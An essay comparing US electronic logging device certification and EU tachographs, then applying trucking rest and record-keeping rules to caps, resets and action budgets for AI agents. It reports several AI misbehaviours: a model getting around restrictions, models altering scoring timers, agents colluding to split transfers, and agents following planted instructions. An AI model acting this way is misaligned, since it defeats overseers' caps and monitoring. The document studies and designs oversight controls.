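FMCSA has relied on revocations to deal with those devices. The table uses the agency's notices, including *Removed ELDs December 30 2025* (FMCSA, 2025) and FMCSA (2026), and press reports of other notices. The figure for most of 2025 comes from *FMCSA Toughens ELD Certification Process* (Transport Topics). Later figures come from *FMCSA moves against non-compliant ELDs* (Overdrive, 2025), Heavy Duty Trucking, CDLLife, *FMCSA drops 10 ELDs from registered devices list* (Guthrie, 2026), and *Five electronic logging devices removed from FMCSA registry over compliance issues* (FleetOwner, 2026).

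| Date | Devices removed |
|---|---|
| January to November 2025 | 25 |
| 8 December 2025 | 3 |
| 30 December 2025 | 5 |
| 13 January 2026 | 4 |
| February 2026 | 9 |
| 4 March 2026 | 14 |
| July 2026 | 10 |
| August 2026 | 5 |
| 12 November 2026 | 133 |

The 2025 entries add up to 33, which is a minimum. Wilkens counted at least 79 revocations from January 2025 to June 2026, 19 more than the table shows for those months. Totals also depend on what counts as a device, because FMCSA lists Android and iPhone versions of the same product separately. If Wilkens's count is right, the agency had revoked at least 215 devices by mid-November 2026.

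In the November action, FMCSA revoked 121 devices and suppliers voluntarily withdrew another 12, which is why some reports give 121 and others 133. FleetOwner's *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (2026) gives the lower figure. Carriers have until January 2027 to replace the revoked devices.

A revocation does not prove fraud. In its notices, FMCSA usually says only that the supplier failed to meet the minimum requirements, which could mean a faulty data transfer or a secret editing tool. In *FMCSA's ELD registry cleanup*, one supplier told Overdrive that it had already made the changes the agency requested and did not know what was still wrong.

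### The dispute over independent testing

ATA wants approved outside bodies to certify devices, as in Canada, and regulators to keep auditing the devices once they are on the market. Brenna Lyles, its senior director of safety policy, said the fraud matters mainly because it lets drivers evade the hours limits. ATA's members also have a commercial interest, since carriers that obey the limits compete with carriers that do not. In November 2026, an ATA working group made six recommendations and believed FMCSA could carry out three of them fairly quickly without new regulations (Lockridge, 2026, *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification*).

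OOIDA and ATA both supported the November removals, Guthrie (2026) reports in *ATA, OOIDA back FMCSA ELD removals*. They disagree about the mandate itself, which OOIDA wants repealed. When OOIDA asked for an exemption for small carriers in 2017, it complained that the government was making truckers buy devices that nobody had certified. Certification matters to OOIDA's members while the mandate lasts, because an owner-operator who buys a device in good faith has to pay for another if FMCSA revokes it.

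FMCSA has tightened its own checks but has not adopted independent testing. It argues that the new vetting will block bad devices before they are listed and spare carriers the cost of replacing them. Ending self-certification would probably require changing the regulation. In summer 2025 the government planned to propose new ELD rules in May 2026, but the agency was still considering changes to its oversight in late October 2026, Garner-Bunch reported.

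ATA has the better case on testing, although a test before sale would not be enough. Even after a laboratory confirms that a device preserves original entries and prevents driving time from being shortened, the supplier could change its server software or its staff could edit the database by hand. ATA's proposal for continued auditing is therefore at least as important as the initial test. Regulators could also require each device to send a signed copy of the day's log to an outside archive every night, so that a supplier could not rewrite last week's log when an inspector asks for it. Similarly, an AI developer could rewrite the log of its agents' actions if it held the only copy.

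Suppliers would pass the cost of testing on to truckers. But if dozens of brands share the same software, one test could cover them all, and failing it could remove them all from the market.

Independent tests could also cover security against outsiders. In 2024, researchers at Colorado State University showed that an attacker could wirelessly take control of a common type of ELD, and that the attack could spread from one truck to another. The attacker could do more than falsify a log, because an ELD is connected to the truck's internal network.

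### How the European tachograph differs

The European Union has required a recording device in most heavy trucks for decades. The modern version, the digital tachograph, records driving automatically, while the driver selects other work, availability or rest. EU governments control much more of the system than the US government does.

| | US logging device | EU digital tachograph |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The supplier certifies it, and FMCSA reviews the application | A national authority approves it after outside tests |
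| Driver's identity | An account that the carrier sets up | A personal card from a public authority |
| Signing key | The supplier controls it | Secure chips in the tachograph and the card hold separate keys |
| Source of movement data | The truck's engine computer | A sealed sensor, usually on the gearbox |
| Installation | The carrier or driver can do it | An approved workshop does it and inspects the device every two years |
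| Loading, waiting and rest | The driver declares them | The driver declares them |

A manufacturer cannot sell a tachograph until outside bodies have tested its security, its functions and its ability to work with other makers' equipment. These tests are required for type approval, the government's approval of a product design, and they give regulators a chance to find a secret editing tool before any truck carries the device.

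Each driver may have only one valid card. Before issuing one, the national authority checks with other EU countries that the driver does not already hold a card. To create a false co-driver, a carrier would therefore need to use another person's card or deceive the issuing authority, whereas on an ELD it can do so by changing a digit.

The tachograph and the driver's card each keep a copy of the driver's activities. When someone downloads the data, the device or card adds a cryptographic signature, which inspectors can verify through a chain of certificates back to a European authority. A forger who rewrote yesterday's log would have to change both copies or explain why they differ. The driver also carries one copy away from the truck, so a supplier cannot alter the record from its own servers.

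### Fraud against the tachograph

Carriers and drivers have nevertheless cheated on tachographs for as long as they have had them. Some have used magnets to disrupt the movement sensor, so the device records rest while the truck is moving. Others have installed hidden electronics that interfere with the sensor's signal. In 2009 the European Commission issued guidance to help inspectors find such equipment. Drivers also borrow colleagues' cards or keep using cards they have reported lost.

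In response, regulators have required new tachographs since 2012 to compare the sensor's signal with a second, independent source of movement data. "Smart" tachographs, required in new trucks since June 2019, also record satellite positions at certain times and can use short-range radio to alert inspectors to possible tampering while the truck is moving. If a driver blocks the gearbox sensor, the recorded positions can show that the truck moved during a supposed rest.

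The workshops are another weak point. They seal the sensor and calibrate the device, so a dishonest workshop can help a carrier cheat and then certify the device as compliant. EU law requires governments to approve and audit workshops and to guard against conflicts of interest between workshops and the carriers they serve. Overseeing workshops is easier than overseeing every carrier, but the system still depends on how well each country oversees them.

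Roadside figures cannot show whether fraud is more common in Europe or the United States, because inspectors look for different things and select trucks differently. The European design makes some kinds of fraud harder. A typical tachograph fraud requires equipment in the truck or another person's card, both of which an inspector can find, while a supplier of US logging devices can rewrite a log remotely from another country and leave nothing in the cab. But the tachograph makes it no harder for a driver to select rest and then spend three hours loading.

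## What a reset could clear for an AI agent

A restart makes a truck driver safer only if the driver sleeps during the 34 hours. Companies that sell AI agents also set caps and offer resets, but these mostly restore the customer's allowance without changing the agent. A restart rule for agents would have to specify what the reset changes besides the allowance.

### Limits in use in 2026

The caps most customers run into are usage allowances. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gives most subscribers a five-hour allowance and a weekly one, and every request counts toward both. A burst of heavy work can use up the week's allowance before the five hours are over, according to *Claude Code limits, explained*, a guide from ccclub, which makes a usage tracker. On 1 November 2026 Anthropic removed the five-hour limit from its Ultra plan but kept the weekly limits. The guide calls the five-hour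 window "rolling" because it isn't tied to the calendar, but the allowance returns at a single reset time. The window therefore works like a fixed one that starts at a different hour for each account, and a customer can use almost two five-hour allowances around a reset if the weekly limit permits.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has five-hour, weekly or monthly allowances, depending on the plan. OpenAI's *How resets work in Codex* explains that some customers also receive a one-time reset to save for later, and some can buy one. Customers can let the agent itself use a saved reset once 10 percent or less of a main allowance remains. This makes sense for rationing computing capacity, but it would defeat the purpose of a safety rule, because the agent could lift its own cap.

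The companies describe their allowances in those terms. Cohen (2026), an OpenAI engineer who helped build a system that lets customers buy credits and carry on, writes in *Beyond rate limits* that rate limits smooth demand and ensure fair access. When Anthropic announced its weekly limits, it wrote that it wanted to enable round-the-clock use of Claude Code but that a few cases were very costly to support (reproduced in Willison, 2025). One customer had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing on a $200 plan. In May 2026 Anthropic doubled the five-hour allowance on most paid plans because it had secured more capacity (*Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*), which would not be a reason to raise a cap meant to limit harm.

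Customers who leave an agent running unattended can set their own caps. LinuxJedi, a software developer's blog, describes a Claude Code option that limits a run's cost in dollars. Another option limits the number of turns, but Claude CLI Mastery, a user guide, warns that one turn can include several actions and that the user can resume a capped run where it stopped. A run can also exceed its dollar limit, because the software checks the total only between turns. In a test described in Ozmen's *Why --max-budget-usd Is Not a Hard Cap*, a run with a budget of 5 cents cost 15.2 cents. Developers can also cap running time or the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

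An agent can often start other agents to do parts of its work, which raises the same problem as a driver with several employers. Docker, a company that makes software for running programs, gives all the agents in a run one shared budget. If each agent had its own budget, a run could multiply its cap by starting more agents. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes that when an agent delegates work, its budget may only shrink.

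These caps protect the customer's money and limit harm only incidentally. An agent with a two-dollar budget can still delete a database with its first command.

OpenAI has introduced a safety stop triggered by what an agent does, regardless of how many actions it has taken. The company paused internal access to a model built to work for very long periods after staff saw it get around restrictions. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the monitor the company added before restoring limited access. The monitor examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session if it finds signs that the model is bypassing a boundary. The user then decides whether to continue.

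### Four things called a reset

A driver's restart sets the count of hours back to zero and gives the driver time to recover. For an AI agent these are separate operations, and "reset" can refer to at least four different ones. One resets the agent's working memory, which is the text the model reads before each action, including its instructions, its earlier actions and their results.

| Reset | What it changes | Hazard it can remove | What it leaves |
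|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing the counter | The remaining allowance | None | Everything else |
| Clearing the working memory | The text the model reads before acting | Errors that come from that text | Changed files, sent messages, saved notes |
| Restoring the systems | Files, settings and accounts | Reversible damage, and anything planted there that would help later harm | The agent's memory, and effects elsewhere |
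| Human review | Whatever the reviewer corrects | Faults that the reviewer finds | Missed faults, and harm already done |

Suppose an agent is cleaning up a company's customer records. At action 200 it misreads a rule and starts deleting the wrong records, and at action 300 it emails a customer list to the wrong address. If the operator resets only the action counter, the agent keeps deleting records with a full allowance of actions. If the operator clears its memory, the agent may read the rule correctly next time, unless it saved the misreading in a notes file that the next session loads. Neither step restores the deleted records. Restoring a backup does, but an agent with the same memory would delete them again. A reviewer could find the misread rule and order the misreading cleared from memory and the records restored, but could not recall the email.

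### If the chance of harm is constant

The earlier example assumed a constant hazard of 1 in 10,000 per action. At that rate, a session of 1,000 actions has a 9.5 percent chance of harm, and ten such sessions have a 63 percent chance, the same as one run of 10,000 actions. Resetting the counter after each session doesn't change the total risk, which depends only on how many actions the agent takes.

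Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* applies the same mathematics to agents' failures on long tasks, which it compares to radioactive decay. An atom that has lasted a thousand years has the same median remaining life as a new one. Likewise, an agent with a constant hazard is no more likely to cause harm at action 9,001 than at action 1, so even clearing its memory would not reduce the risk. A cap of 100 actions keeps the total chance of harm at about 1 percent only if the count never restarts.

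### If the chance of harm rises during a session

Now suppose the hazard grows with each step, so that the *n*th action of a session causes harm with probability *an*. Adding this up over a session of *L* actions gives about *aL*²/2 expected harms. If the agent divides *N* actions equally among *m* sessions and each one starts the hazard from zero, the total is

*m* × *a*(*N*/*m*)²/2 = *aN*²/(2*m*).

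Ten short sessions therefore cause a tenth of the expected harm of one long session with the same total number of actions. If *a* is 1 in 5 million, the hazard reaches 1 in 10,000 at action 500. A single session of 1,000 actions then has 0.1 expected harms, and ten sessions of 100 actions have 0.01 in total. This reduction depends on the reset clearing whatever made the hazard rise. If the reset only sets the action counter back to zero, action 101 is as dangerous as it would have been without the reset.

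Fresh starts can also add risk, because the agent has to work out where the last session left off. If each start adds *c* expected harms, the total expected harm becomes *cm* + *aN*²/(2*m*), which is smallest when each session has √(2*c*/*a*) actions. With *c* at 1 in 1,000 and *a* as before, that is 100 actions. Making sessions shorter than that would add more harm through extra starts than it would prevent.

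The hazard could also fall during a session, for instance if an agent makes most of its mistakes while learning its way around an unfamiliar system. If a session's expected harm grows in proportion to *L*^*k*, dividing the work into *m* equal sessions multiplies the total expected harm by *m*^(1−*k*). The rising hazard above corresponds to *k* = 2 and the constant one to *k* = 1. With *k* = 0.6, ten sessions would cause 2.5 times as much expected harm as one. Whether to restart an agent often therefore depends on *k*, which someone has to measure.

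### What success rates on long tasks can tell

The best-known estimate of *k* is below 1. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, records how often agents complete tasks that take people from seconds to many hours. Toby Ord had proposed the constant-hazard model for these results, but gave it up in February 2026 after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that *k* is around 0.6 for most of the models and about 0.37 for people, and concludes that agents' hazard falls as a task goes on.

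*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that this conclusion does not follow. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant hazard of 1 percent per step and the other half 10 percent. The average hazard at the start is 5.5 percent. By step 20 the agent has already failed on most of the hard tasks, so the average hazard across the tasks still running is about 2.2 percent, although no task has become safer. Success curves like those METR fits are compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. The estimate of 0.6 is therefore weak evidence against fresh starts, and experiments that follow the same task step by step are more informative.

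Another limitation is that the experiments below mostly measure errors, which may or may not rise and fall with harm. Failing a task is seldom harmful, and an agent can do harm while completing a task perfectly.

### Whether agents get worse over long sessions

Zhao gave two AI models chains of simple calculations in which each result feeds into the next. One model, Qwen3-8B, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to step 48. The other model, gpt-oss-20b, lost even more accuracy when its chains grew from 48 steps to 96. Errors also came faster in the later part of a chain. If the risk of an error were the same at every step, the chance of getting through 48 steps would be the square of the chance of getting through 24. In four comparisons of this kind, the success rate was between 13 and 63 percentage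 points lower than that.

That is good evidence of a rising hazard on this task. However, the longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the loss on the early steps for Qwen3-8B, and about half of it for gpt-oss-20b. If long input is the problem, a new session that loads the same long instructions will have that problem from the start.

A model's own mistakes can also cause more mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to look up numbers in a list and keep a running total. They replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, some right and some wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Models were less accurate when the history contained more wrong answers. With a fully correct history, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100, so length alone did not explain their errors. Telling models to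 check their own answers did not fully solve the problem. Removing the history reduced the effect, which supports clearing an agent's memory.

But the effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Most agents now reason this way, so this cause of decline may matter less. Zhao's models also reasoned before answering but still did worse on longer chains, so reasoning does not remove every cause of decline.

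Different abilities can decline at different rates within one session. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, process 400 records one at a time in each of 20 runs. The model had to number each record, do a small sum and flag any record it had seen before.

| Ability | Errors in the first 200 steps | Errors in the last 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
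| Recognising repeats | About 1 in 530 steps | About 1 in 90 steps |
| Numbering the records | None | None |

Performance on sums and copying showed no clear trend, but the model got worse at recognising repeated records. It recognised records from 5 or 40 steps back as well late in the session as early on, but it missed some from much further back and began to mistake new records for old ones. Assuming a single hazard that rises with every step is therefore a simplification. An agent that only needs recent information might run for a long time without getting worse, while one that has to remember everything it has done would benefit from an external list of past steps.

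Serval also tested how long an error lasts by making one of the model's record numbers 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When a reminder of the correct number came before each later message, the model returned to the right count within two steps in every run. So the operator may not need to clear the whole memory if somebody can supply the correct value. A fresh session that inherits the wrong value in its notes will keep counting from it.

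Longer sessions might also lead agents away from their goals. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents to maximise profit for a simulated investment fund, then sent them messages favouring environmental goals. Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept almost perfectly to the profit goal over 30 steps. The researchers then had the newer models take over after GPT-4o-mini had drifted for 30 steps. Several continued its investments against their own instructions, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the profit goal.

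Changing the instructions did not always help either. When the researchers replaced the profit goal with an environmental one after 15 steps, the standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. The version of Sonnet that reasons before answering mostly switched. To redirect the models that failed, an operator would have had to clear the history as well. Each experiment used only ten runs per model, and results varied considerably between runs, so the differences between models are less certain than the finding that a bad history can mislead a sound model.

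The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and current agents work for much longer. The most relevant newer evidence is a July 2026 report from OpenAI that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs. After OpenAI trained the long-running model to remember them, it stayed within them for longer. OpenAI gave no figures, but the report suggests that the decline still occurs and that developers can reduce it without restarting the agent.

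Chatbot safeguards have shown a similar weakness. AllMind AI, a news aggregator, quotes OpenAI's admission in August 2025 that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that later training raised the rate of safe responses in long conversations by 50 percent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16 percent in cases involving harm to others. These were internal tests built from difficult cases, so the results give little indication of how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

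### What a cleared memory loses

OpenAI's work on ChatGPT also shows a drawback of starting afresh. A person may show signs of intending harm in one conversation, then make a request in a later one that a model with no memory of the first will treat as ordinary. OpenAI therefore has a model write short safety notes that carry over to later conversations for a limited time. In tests spanning several conversations, OpenAI's updates raised the rate of safe responses by 52 percent in cases of harm to others and 39 percent in suicide and self-harm cases.

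An agent's operator must also choose what a reset clears. Starting a new session clears the mistakes that might have misled the agent, but it also clears the user's warning not to touch a certain folder and the record that the last three login attempts were refused. Someone can exploit this by splitting a harmful job across sessions that each look harmless. The safest reset would probably clear the agent's own record of its reasoning while a separate system kept the prohibitions and warning signs.

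### Why it matters whether progress survives

Developers sometimes test whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own computing infrastructure, by dividing the task into milestones and letting the agent try several times from each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what a test record with no successes implies about a longer series of attempts.

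The calculation uses a published record with four milestones and ten failures at each. The aim is to be 97.5 percent confident that the agent has at most a 1 percent chance of completing the whole task. An attempt is one try at one milestone. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record supports 169 attempts, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps each milestone it has passed, the record supports only 10.

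The gap comes from whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. An agent with an 8.8 percent chance of success at each milestone would still fail forty times in a row 2.5 percent of the time, so the forty recorded failures do not rule out a success rate that high. At that rate, an agent that loses its progress at each failure has to succeed four times in a row, and its chance of doing so from a given start is 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. An agent that keeps its progress needs four successes in total, with any number of failures in between.

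| Attempts | Chance of completion if each failure erases progress | Chance if the agent keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | At most 0.04% | 0.8% |
| 20 | At most 0.1% | 9% |
| 100 | At most 0.6% | 98% |

The last column also shows why zeroing a counter does not help. Suppose a rule stops the agent after 10 attempts, zeroes the count and lets it continue from the milestone it has reached. After 10 more attempts, its chance of having completed the task is 9 percent, the same as with no cap. If the reset also sent the agent back to the beginning, its chance of completing the task in either run of 10 attempts would be about 1.6 percent.

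For a real agent, progress might be a stolen password, an account on another service, a hidden copy of a file or a note about which approach has already failed. Clearing the working memory removes none of these if the agent has stored them elsewhere. Restoring the systems removes what the agent left inside them, but a stolen password still works until somebody changes it. To return the agent to the beginning, a reset would have to remove or invalidate all of these.

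The exact figures depend on two strong assumptions. The first is that the agent's chance of passing a milestone is never higher in real use than in the test, whatever it has done before. An agent that learned from its failures or found a route around a milestone would break this assumption. The second is that the attempts don't share a hidden cause that makes them all succeed. The test record cannot confirm either assumption, and it comes from two early Gemini models. The figures therefore don't establish that 169 attempts by a current agent are safe, but the large difference between erasing progress and keeping it follows from the structure of the task.

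Erasing progress also destroys legitimate work. For ordinary business tasks, Tripathi and colleagues want to preserve progress instead. Once an agent has spent much of its budget without saving anything, their system restricts it to actions that produce a draft or another usable result. This is sensible for the customer, who would otherwise pay for nothing. But the next session starts with whatever the last one saved, so an operator who wants both safety and useful work has to decide what may carry over.

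### Applying the restart rule to agents

The trucking restart assumes that fatigue builds up over several days. Agents do not tire, and a model's parameters normally stay the same throughout a session, but text builds up, including the model's own errors. The experiments support a limited analogy between this buildup and fatigue, strongest for models that do not reason before answering and for tasks that require a long memory. They do not support a particular number of actions after which every agent should start afresh.

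A rest also has to clear what has built up during work. Software can delete an agent's working memory completely and at once, whereas a driver may need several nights to recover. Operators rarely want a full deletion, and many agents instead summarise a long session and continue from the summary. That summary can preserve an error that the reset should have removed.

Time off restores drivers only if they sleep enough during it, and similarly, an agent has been reset only if its memory has been cleared. When a user resumes a capped run where it stopped, the agent gets a new allowance but keeps its old memory. Counting this as a fresh start would be like letting drivers restart their weekly count of hours by changing trucks.

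The analogy is weakest when it comes to the condition that nothing else important has accumulated. A driver's long-term health may suffer even if each restart restores alertness, and an agent's effects on the world can be just as lasting. Ending the session does not recover money sent to a fraudster or data leaked to the public. A cap can limit the total of such actions only if it never restarts, or restarts only after somebody has dealt with the consequences.

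The truck restart limits a driver's hours partly because it takes 34 hours, whereas a new agent session starts in seconds. Suppose an agent may take 1,000 actions before a reset, uses them up in ten minutes and needs five seconds to restart. It can take about 142,800 actions a day, compared with 144,000 without a cap. At a constant hazard of 1 in 10,000 per action, the capped agent would cause an average of about 14 harms a day.

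A regulator or developer could require a minimum interval between resets, as FMCSA did for truck drivers from 2013 to 2014. With one reset every 24 hours, the same agent would average 1,000 actions a day and cause a harm about once every ten days, although it could still take 2,000 actions in quick succession around a reset. Harm would accumulate more slowly, giving people time to notice a problem and stop the agent, but each action would be as risky as before.

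Tying the reset to a human review could do more, because some faults, like the wrong number in Serval's experiment, persist until somebody finds them. Suppose each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of introducing such a fault, and every later action does damage. Over 1,000 actions without a review, about 50 would be damaging on average. If a reviewer checked the work after every 100 actions and always found the fault, the average would be about 5. The formula is the same as for a rising hazard, *aN*²/(2*m*), with *m* now the number of reviewed stretches. Reviews can therefore reduce harm even when the chance of a new fault stays the same. They can't prevent harm from an action that does all its damage at once, such as leaking a file, unless the reviewer sees the action before it takes effect.

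Reviews are slow, so they limit the agent's pace as a minimum interval would. At ten seconds per action, a reviewer needs almost three hours to check 1,000 actions that the agent completed in ten minutes. Operators will be tempted to skim or to approve everything, and a reset after such a review is little better than setting the counter to zero without one.

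## Who keeps the count of an AI agent's actions

A cap on an AI agent's actions works only if somebody counts the actions correctly. An agent that reported only half of its actions could take twice as many as its budget allows, just as truck drivers worked past their hours limits by leaving work out of their logs.

Either the agent or its runtime (the software that runs the agent and passes its actions to the outside world) can keep the count. Somebody outside the company operating the agent can also hold or check the record. The closest equivalents in trucking are, respectively, the paper log, the ELD and the European tachograph.

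| Who keeps the count | Closest match | What the count can miss | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Paper log | Whatever the agent omits or miscounts | A court can fine a driver for a false log, but not an agent |
| The runtime | ELD | Actions that bypass the runtime, and whatever a recorded command sets off | A runtime can block an action, but an ELD cannot stop a truck |
| An outside party | Tachograph | Whatever never reaches the outside party | A tachograph has its own sensor, but an auditor often depends on the operator's data |

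Letting the agent report its own use is easy but has the same weakness as the paper log. In 2025 the evaluator METR reported that some leading AI models had altered the timers used to score their work. An agent can also miscount when it gains nothing by doing so, as the model in Serval's record-numbering experiment did. The agent's account can still help explain why it deleted a file, since no meter records the reason, but the operator should not rely on that account for the total.

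A runtime counts each request that passes through it, whatever the agent reports. It can also block requests to enforce a cap, whereas an ELD records a twelfth hour of driving without preventing it. But just as an ELD can't detect work at a loading dock, a runtime can miss what a script does. If an agent writes a script that emails 500 customers and then runs it, the runtime may record only two actions. The operator has to count the emails at the mail server. An agent that can write to the computer its runtime runs on might also change the counter, so the count should be kept on a separate machine.

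The company that operates an agent often controls the runtime and could rewrite the log, as FMCSA accused some ELD suppliers of doing. An outside party can guard against this by keeping a copy of the log, just as a European driver's card keeps a copy of the driver's record. Testing the runtime in advance, as the EU tests tachographs, would help less because developers update it often. The best outside evidence comes from organisations that make their own records, such as the bank that executes an agent's payments. Like a trucker's fuel receipts, these records are hard to fake but cover only part of the work.

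### Fifty agents and one limit

A runtime can count each agent's actions correctly and still miss a dangerous total. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates fifty agents that each buy supplies for one of a company's product lines. Each agent can spend up to $50,000 per order, and the number of orders it can place in a given period is also limited. The company accepts a risk of $250,000 per trading day, counting only the money it could not recover from the purchases. At the simulated rates, the agents propose about 25 orders on an ordinary day. When an alert about a supplier's rising prices gives them all a reason to buy at once, they propose about 125 more within a twentieth of the day.

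Every order passed its own check, but the agents together exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. The excess grew with the number of agents because each new one had its own allowance while the company's limit stayed the same. When all fifty agents shared a single ledger, their total stayed within the limit in all 300 runs.

| Number of agents | Exposure with separate checks, as a multiple of the limit | Exposure with a shared ledger |
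|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within the limit | About 0.48 |
| 50 | 2.4 | About 0.48 |
| 200 | 9.7 | About 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 48 | About 0.48 |

Mohammadi also tried a simpler control that halts all the agents once their losses reach the limit. It did almost as well when it received loss data instantly, ending at 1.03 times the limit. When the data arrived a twentieth of a day late, exposure reached 2.2 times the limit, because the agents had already placed orders that nobody could take back.

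### Reserving before acting

The shared ledger avoids this delay because the runtime sets part of the budget aside before an order goes out. The amount is a cautious estimate of what the company would lose on the order after refunds and other recovery, and the real loss should exceed it only 5 percent of the time. In the simulation, the average loss is 25 percent of an order's value and the cautious estimate is 52 percent. A $50,000 order therefore uses $26,000 of the budget, and nine such orders fit within $250,000. Because the estimate is about twice the average loss, setting aside the whole budget corresponds to about $120,000 of actual losses, which explains the 0.48 in the table.

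The runtime first reserves the charge, then confirms it if the order goes through or cancels it if the order fails. Suppose the company has already used $210,000 of its budget when two agents each want to place a $50,000 order.

| Event | Reserved | Confirmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | $0 | $210,000 | $210,000 |
| Agent A asks to order | $26,000 | $210,000 | $236,000 |
| Agent B asks to order, and the runtime refuses | $26,000 | $210,000 | $236,000 |
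| The supplier rejects A's order | $0 | $210,000 | $210,000 |
| Agent B asks again | $26,000 | $210,000 | $236,000 |
| B's order goes through | $0 | $236,000 | $236,000 |

If the runtime counted only completed orders, both agents would see $40,000 available and proceed, and the total could reach $262,000. Limits on pilots' hours similarly apply to hours that are planned but not yet flown.

An order also counts toward the budget of the agent's workflow, such as a department's purchasing. The runtime has to check that the agent's, the workflow's and the company's budgets can all cover the charge, and reserve it in all three at once. Otherwise two agents could still claim the same money between one check and the next.

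### Why the agent never sets the price

An agent that set its own charges could describe an irreversible bank transfer as refundable and have too little deducted from its budget, much as drivers logged loading as rest. In Mohammadi's design, the runtime works out the type of action from the tool that the agent calls, the tool's signed specification and the service that receives the request. A receipt later confirms what happened. If the runtime cannot identify the action, it applies the highest charge among the types that fit. Unlike a driver with an ELD, the agent declares nothing itself. The design still requires trust in the people who write and audit the list of charges.

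Charging by value also makes it pointless to split one large act into many small ones. If an order of value *v* uses 0.52*v* of the budget, then *n* orders of *v*/*n* use *n* × 0.52*v*/*n*, which is the same amount. In one test, colluding agents split a $1.5 million transfer into pieces small enough to pass the individual checks, and with those checks alone, the whole sum went through. The shared ledger let through only $459,000, however small the pieces were. Limiting each agent to 5 percent of the shared budget reduced that to $200,000.

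### Refills and exceptions

Whoever sets the budget also decides how often it refills. Mohammadi suggests short windows to limit bursts and longer ones to limit slow campaigns. Pilots have several caps for the same reason. In a test with three windows, an attacker who paced a campaign across them got 72 percent of it through, because the budget refilled each time. Each refill means the company accepts another $250,000 of risk in the next period, without recovering any money. A company that could not bear that risk every day also needs a longer window.

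The ledger can block legitimate work between refills. In the simulation, all routine orders placed before the price alert went through, but only 14 percent of the orders the alert triggered did. Once those orders had used up the budget, routine orders also had to wait for the refill.

A designated authority can approve a set number of exceptions in each window to keep urgent work going. The runtime charges them to a separate account and leaves the ordinary limit unchanged, so the record shows that somebody accepted the extra risk. With 50 exceptions allowed per window, activity after the burst recovered to 93 percent, and exposure rose by $75,000. Mohammadi does not count approved exposure as a breach, so a company that granted exceptions freely could lose more than $250,000 without any breach appearing in the results.

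### Where a shared ledger fails

The ledger's perfect record depends on correct prices and a suitable budget. Mohammadi also tested the ledger without them, dividing the trading day into 1,000 steps.

| Condition | Share of runs over the limit |
|---|---|
| Correct prices, budget equal to the limit | 0% |
| Prices half as high as they should be | 32% |
| Budget twice the limit | Up to 33% |
| Colluding agents pass off final transfers as refundable | 77% |
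| The alert also cuts average recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| The same, with prices corrected five steps later | 39% |

Falling recovery is the most troubling case, because every agent follows the rules and the ledger still shows the company within its limit. If purchases lose 75 percent of their value but the runtime charges only 52 percent, a ledger filled to its limit with such purchases understates expected losses by about $360,000. Correcting the charge ten steps (a hundredth of a day) late was no better than not correcting it at all.

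AI agents are likely to fail together. Mohammadi analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public tests of agents. In one test, agents working on different tasks came across the same planted instruction, and on average 84 percent of them took the same outside action. One driver's fatigue does not make the rest of a fleet tired, so hours-of-service rules never had to deal with failures that spread this way.

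The budget results all come from a simulation in which Mohammadi chose the pattern of losses. A real company would have to estimate that pattern, and may have no sensible dollar figure for leaked data or a damaged reputation.

The cautious 5 percent level also misses rare disasters. Suppose an action has a 4 percent chance of losing $1 million and otherwise loses nothing. The charge is the smallest amount that the loss has at most a 5 percent chance of exceeding, which is zero for this action. Fifty agents could each take it without using any of the budget, yet if the risks were independent, there would be an 87 percent chance of at least one $1 million loss. Mohammadi notes that the ledger could use another measure of risk, such as the average of the worst 5 percent of outcomes. That would make the charge $800,000.

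### Pricing an action against a safer one

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) treats each action as a small risk to insure. The runtime compares the agent's proposed action with a fixed, safer alternative. If the agent proposes deleting a database table, the alternative is to log the request without carrying it out. For a large refund, the alternative is a draft that a person has to approve. The runtime estimates how much more the proposed action could lose than the alternative. If this amount, called the reserve, fits within the remaining budget, the agent may go ahead. Otherwise, the runtime carries out the safer alternative or refers the matter to a person.

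Chen's runtime, like Mohammadi's, calculates how much each action takes from the budget without relying on the agent, and it counts the parts of a split action together. But it does not return a reserve when an action turns out well, so the budget runs out sooner. If it cannot tell which action the agent means, it lists up to five plausible readings and uses the highest reserve among them. The same proposals under the same conditions must produce the same decisions, which would let an outside auditor rerun a log and check each decision.

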